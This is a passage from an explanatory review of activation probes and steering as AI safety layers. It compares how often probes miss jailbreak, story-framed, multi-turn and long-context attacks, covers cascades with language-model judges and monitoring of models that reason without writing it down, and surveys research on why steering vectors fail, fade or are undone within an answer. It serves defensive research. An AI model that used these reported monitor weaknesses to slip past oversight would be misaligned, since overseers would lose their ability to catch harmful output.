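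The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged. The attention probe is an earlier design that learns how much weight to give each token. For the story attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a narrative.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
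|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

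The new design solved most of the length problem without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive because the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory. Neither approach helped much against story attacks, and multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included some. Gemini did better on both kinds of attack when asked to judge the prompts, but it still missed one in five story attacks.

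The miss rates partly reflect the choice of threshold. Attacks are rare, so Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions much less weight, and their preferred probe flagged 6.7% of the short questions and 11.5% of the multi-turn conversations. An operator whose customers are mostly security professionals would probably want different weights.

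The findings informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also process only the input, so the results do not show how well a boundary would work on Gemini's answers.

### A study where most changes did little harm

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. The probe reads the hidden state of every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data,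 compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text.

To study transfer, the researchers trained on one kind of conversation and tested on another, changing one condition at a time. The conditions were whether the tools really ran or a language model made up their results, whether requests were direct or adversarial, and whether DeepSeek or Beam generated the conversations. They tested each change in both directions, for six tests in total. The score was a version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms, again scaled so that guessing gives 0.5. It changed by at most 0.012 in five of the tests. In the sixth, training on DeepSeek's conversations and testing on Beam's lowered it from 0.926 to 0.897.

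These changes were much smaller than those in the other studies. All the conversations came from one synthetic data campaign, so the same system had generated them and the same kinds of cyberattack appeared throughout. A probe trained only on the campaign scored 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors. A probe trained on a mixture of all these sources scored 0.836 on the same conversations, with slightly fewer training passages, and its score on the campaign's own conversations was only 0.007 lower. Most changes therefore had little effect because the conditions were so similar, but the benefit of mixed training data is encouraging.

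Alfano and colleagues also avoided the jump in length that caused trouble for Gemini's probes, because their training conversations ran up to 221,000 tokens. Their labels were also more precise. In a separate comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on either labels for individual passages or one label for each whole conversation. The probes trained on passage labels scored about 0.90 for locating harmful requests, and those trained on conversation labels scored about 0.64.

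This matters for SaP and BarrierSteer because they label whole answers, so even a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the answer turns harmful later. The effect is probably smaller for them, since a single answer is much shorter than these conversations, but finer labels would be an obvious improvement to try.

Even with broad training data, one threshold produced very different rates of false alarms:

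| Source of the test conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding sessions | – | 0.6% |
| Synthetic campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but the general pattern is clear. An operator who moves a probe or projection layer to a new application should remeasure how often it acts on harmless text, even if the model and boundary stay the same.

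The probe also did well on recorded attacks. Gray Swan's automated attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts, and the probe flagged enough of the successful ones to cut that rate to 0.56%. However, the attacker never interacted with the probe and so couldn't learn to avoid it. BarrierSteer did much worse against an attack that could adapt, and the probe may too.

### Probes as a first check

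Because learned boundaries misclassify some inputs, developers often combine a probe with a slower and more accurate check. The probe adds little computation because it reads hidden states the model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

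Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepted prompts below the lower one, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems of this kind.

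The second check, by the language model, helps only when the probe is unsure. If a new kind of attack gets a very low score, the system accepts it without this check. Some harmless requests on dangerous subjects may also score high enough for the system to flag them without it. Sending a small random sample of all prompts to the language model would help an operator notice both problems.

Another reason for Anthropic to monitor hidden states is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which may make problems harder to spot in their written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These describe what the model seems to be representing, whereas a probe only returns a score. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough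 to be a primary line of defence.

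## How reliably a change to the hidden state changes the text

Even if a learned boundary classified every hidden state correctly, a safety layer might not produce safe text. The layer changes a vector, and the rest of the model then turns that vector into words. In experiments, changing the vector often affects the output less than intended, and for some inputs it has the opposite effect.

### How unlikely a forbidden token can become

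Changing the hidden state is a soft constraint, so it cannot make any string impossible. It can make a forbidden token $f$ very unlikely by keeping its logit well below that of some allowed token $a$. If the gap is at least $m$, then

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{z_f}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} \le \frac{e^{z_f}}{e^{z_a}} = e^{-(z_a - z_f)} \le e^{-m}$$

The first inequality holds because the sum includes $e^{z_a}$. If the gap holds at every step, the probability that $f$ appears anywhere in $T$ tokens is at most $T e^{-m}$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances.

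With $m = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this limit is about 4.5%. Raising $m$ to 20 lowers it to about two in a million. Forbidding 100 tokens instead of one makes the limit 100 times as large. Under greedy decoding, any positive gap is enough to exclude a forbidden token, because the decoder always picks the token with the highest score.

A program that edits the last hidden state can calculate the gap directly:

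$$z_a - z_f = \frac{\langle w_a - w_f,\ g \odot h\rangle}{\sigma(h)}$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_f$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, $g$ is a fixed list of scaling factors, and $\sigma(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$. The program can adjust $h$ until the gap is large enough, but the gap has an upper limit because dividing by $\sigma(h)$ gives every hidden state the same length before $g$ rescales it.

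After an edit at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, 19 more layers process the result, and each can amplify, shrink or redirect the change. A worst-case bound multiplies together the largest amplification each layer allows. If each layer could at most double a change, the bound would allow it to grow 524,288-fold, which is too loose to tell us almost anything about the final logits. None of the guarantees for hidden-state methods described so far covers a series of layers like this between the edit and the output, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

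### Inputs that move the wrong way

Many of these experiments use steering vectors, fixed vectors that an operator adds to the hidden state to encourage or discourage a behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested them on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Most of the sets each covered a single behaviour, such as accepting changes to the model's goals.

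The researchers calculated each vector by averaging the difference in hidden state between the answer that showed the behaviour and the other answer to the same question. They then added the vector to the hidden state at several strengths on new questions and measured the gap between the two answers' logits.

The steering vectors usually worked on average, but for several behaviours they moved the logits the wrong way on almost half of the questions. These shifts didn't always change the model's answer. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. For some behaviours, steering worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, although the desired answer had each label equally often in the training data.

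Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to behave the opposite way. Steering became weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical order). The steering vectors tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a problem for safety because an operator most needs steering when a prompt has made the model behave unusually.

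*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether better training prompts make steering more reliable. It compares seven kinds of prompt on 36 of these behaviours, again with Llama-2-7B. The prompts differ in whether they include an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Each combination of behaviour and prompt type used 250 training samples and 500 test questions.

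All seven kinds of vector worked on average, and none was clearly best. On about a third of the test questions, the model's answers still moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.

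These percentages come from small, old models answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not carry over to current models in conversation. Judging by AlphaSteer's tests, refusal also seems easier to steer than most of these behaviours. Steering often failed to keep the Taboo descriptions within the rules. Success with one behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that steering will work for another.

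### Why one vector may not suit every input

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual training differences pointed in similar directions and when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

To see why agreement matters, suppose one input needs its hidden state to change by $(3, 4)$ and another by $(-1, -4)$. The steering vector is their average, $(1, 0)$, which moves the first input partly in the right direction and the second in the wrong one. Making the vector stronger increases the second input's error. The two changes also mostly cancel when averaged, so the steering vector has length 1, while the changes have an average length of about 4.6.

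Braun measured this cancellation in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Their lengths varied by similar proportions for easy and hard behaviours, so choosing a better steering strength would probably not solve the problem.

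For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, steering raised the desired answer's logit relative to the other answer's by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the kind of prompt. If the two answers had started out equally likely, that shift would give the desired one a probability of about 89% to 96%. But on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, steering lowered the desired answer's relative logit. For the six hardest behaviours, it did so on about half the questions, and the average effect was negative with some kinds of prompt.

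Agreement among the training differences is a better guide to how well steering works when comparing behaviours than when comparing training prompts. Braun found that adding instructions or examples to the prompts made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. The extra agreement may reflect what the prompts had in common rather than the behaviour itself.

The thesis concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a non-linear way. This is plausible, but the experiments tested only constant vectors. A more direct test would compare constant vectors with more flexible corrections on the same questions.

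### Later layers that compensate

A change in the right direction can also fade before it reaches the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention block's output with the output the same block produced for a different prompt, which normally lowers the logit of the model's original answer. When the block was in the middle of the network, changes in later blocks made up for about 70% of the drop.

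When part of a model is removed, the rest can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a head improved the prediction.

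They attributed possibly 30% of the effect to normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the hidden state, and dividing by this shorter length enlarges what remains.

More recent work suggests that much of the compensation was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false and varied the strength of the signal that carried most of the answer. They found that a later component's contribution was roughly a straight line,

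$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ acts as a counterweight. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a token's logit and a counterweight takes away half of that, for a net effect of 1. Removing the early component also removes the opposition, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. By the same arithmetic, a steering vector that adds 2 to the signal would raise the logit by only 1.

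Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 strengthened it. They had picked components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may be unusual. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of this compensation in the cases they checked. The study covers one task and one answer token, and the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range.

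In steering experiments, changes fade in a similar way. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model's representation of happiness at one layer. The effect appeared at that layer but disappeared a few layers later, and the model's behaviour did not change. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that diffusion language models corrected most of a change made at layer 6, although extreme changes persisted. Normalisation can weaken steering too. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors added at layers 23 and 24 of a mathematics model worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Moving the layer-24 vector past the next normalisation step largely solved the problem.

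### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from steering partway through a response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better answer, although the steering was still on.

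Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the larger model's rate to 14.8%. These figures count only recoveries stated explicitly in the text, so they could miss others.

Much of this self-correction seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But reading the text did not fully explain why the model stayed on topic afterwards.

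McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer. A model steered towards refusal might start to refuse and then go back to answering the user's harmful question. They steered models only towards irrelevant topics, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen.

### The cost of pushing harder

An operator can try to overcome these effects by making a larger change to the hidden state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows how large the change may have to be. The researchers gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. A steering vector could restore the correct behaviour. The researchers compared the vector's length with that of the natural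 change, the difference between the hidden states for the shuffled and correct examples.

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors scaled down to the natural size had very little effect. Copying in the hidden state from the correct examples at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones. Shih and colleagues studied one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so other behaviours may need smaller changes. Still, the result suggests that when a projection method makes the smallest change that brings a state inside a safe set, that change may be too small to alter the text.

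Large changes to a hidden state have side effects, partly because of normalisation. If a hidden state has length 10 and an operator adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to it, the new length is about 41. After normalisation, the original component is about a quarter of the size it would have been without the change.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of steering methods in which every method made models worse at following instructions as the strength increased. In later layers, stronger steering made the target concept appear more often. In earlier layers, the concept appeared more often at first and then less, so beyond some strength, steering harder reduced both the concept's frequency and the model's ability to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that weak steering had little effect, while strong steering led to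 repetition and incoherent text.

Changing the hidden state can also impair reasoning. Mathematics scores were lower under BarrierSteer's strongest settings. Scores also fell when Sheng and colleagues added the refusal direction to every prompt, though some of the failures may have been refusals.

### Testing a behaviour and layer in advance

A few measurements that take little compute can identify steering that is unlikely to work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's, a method called the logit lens, and measures how often the correct next token ranks first.

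Across 24 simple subjects with two possible answers each, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The accuracy reached about 70% on questions about continents, where steering Llama-8B raised the target answer's probability by 77 percentage points. It stayed below 5% on questions about odd and even numbers, where steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

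The test also helps to choose a layer. Researchers often steer in the middle of the network, but on Gemma-2-2B this did not change answers from "London" to "Paris", whereas steering at a later layer chosen using the test did. To compare side effects, Billa divided the gain in the target's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, this ratio was 0.84 at the chosen layer and 0.094 in the middle, so steering at the later layer gave about nine times as much gain relative to its side effects.

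The method has limits as a safety check. It requires single-token answers, and its predictions across subjects failed when the subjects had different formats and numbers of answers (correlation 0.18, not statistically significant). Refusal is not a single token. In a small Llama model, Billa could steer refusal from the middle layer, where harmful and harmless prompts were already well separated. The separation measure that Braun and colleagues used may therefore be a better first test for refusal. An operator can calculate it from the hidden states already collected to build the vector.

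### Corrections that depend on the input

If different inputs need different changes, a correction can take the hidden state into account. In the two-input example above, suppose the hidden states are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Multiplying them by one matrix gives both of the required changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

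AlphaSteer uses such a matrix, and it caused far fewer refusals of harmless questions than adding the same vector for every prompt. However, the correction must be calculated from activations that contain the relevant information. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that a correction calculated only from a feed-forward block's output is a constant vector if that output is always zero. A correction calculated from the full hidden state after the block can still vary with the input.

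Shih and colleagues demonstrated this more precisely by training a model to follow a series of moves in a puzzle and write down the puzzle's current state after each one. They left the written text unchanged but shifted the hidden state at that point by the average difference between hidden states for the current value and those for the value they wanted. The model then applied the next move to the new value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

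This worked because training had given the model a clear internal record of the state, and the researchers knew both the current value and the rule for updating it. A safety layer for ordinary conversation has no equally exact rule for what should follow when it changes a value such as "harmful".

### Steering several layers and every token

A correction is harder for later layers to undo when it is repeated at several layers. In *Stories in Space*, the effect faded when the researchers steered one layer but lasted to the output when they steered eight consecutive layers. The copying experiment by Shih and colleagues also supports intervening at more than one layer, although copying whole hidden states changes much more than adding a single vector does.

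The correction usually has to continue from token to token as well. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that changing the hidden state at one token had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next, and recommends applying the change repeatedly during generation. Each repetition can also disturb unrelated parts of the answer, so an operator who applies the change at more layers or tokens should measure fluency and accuracy again, and may need to make each change weaker.
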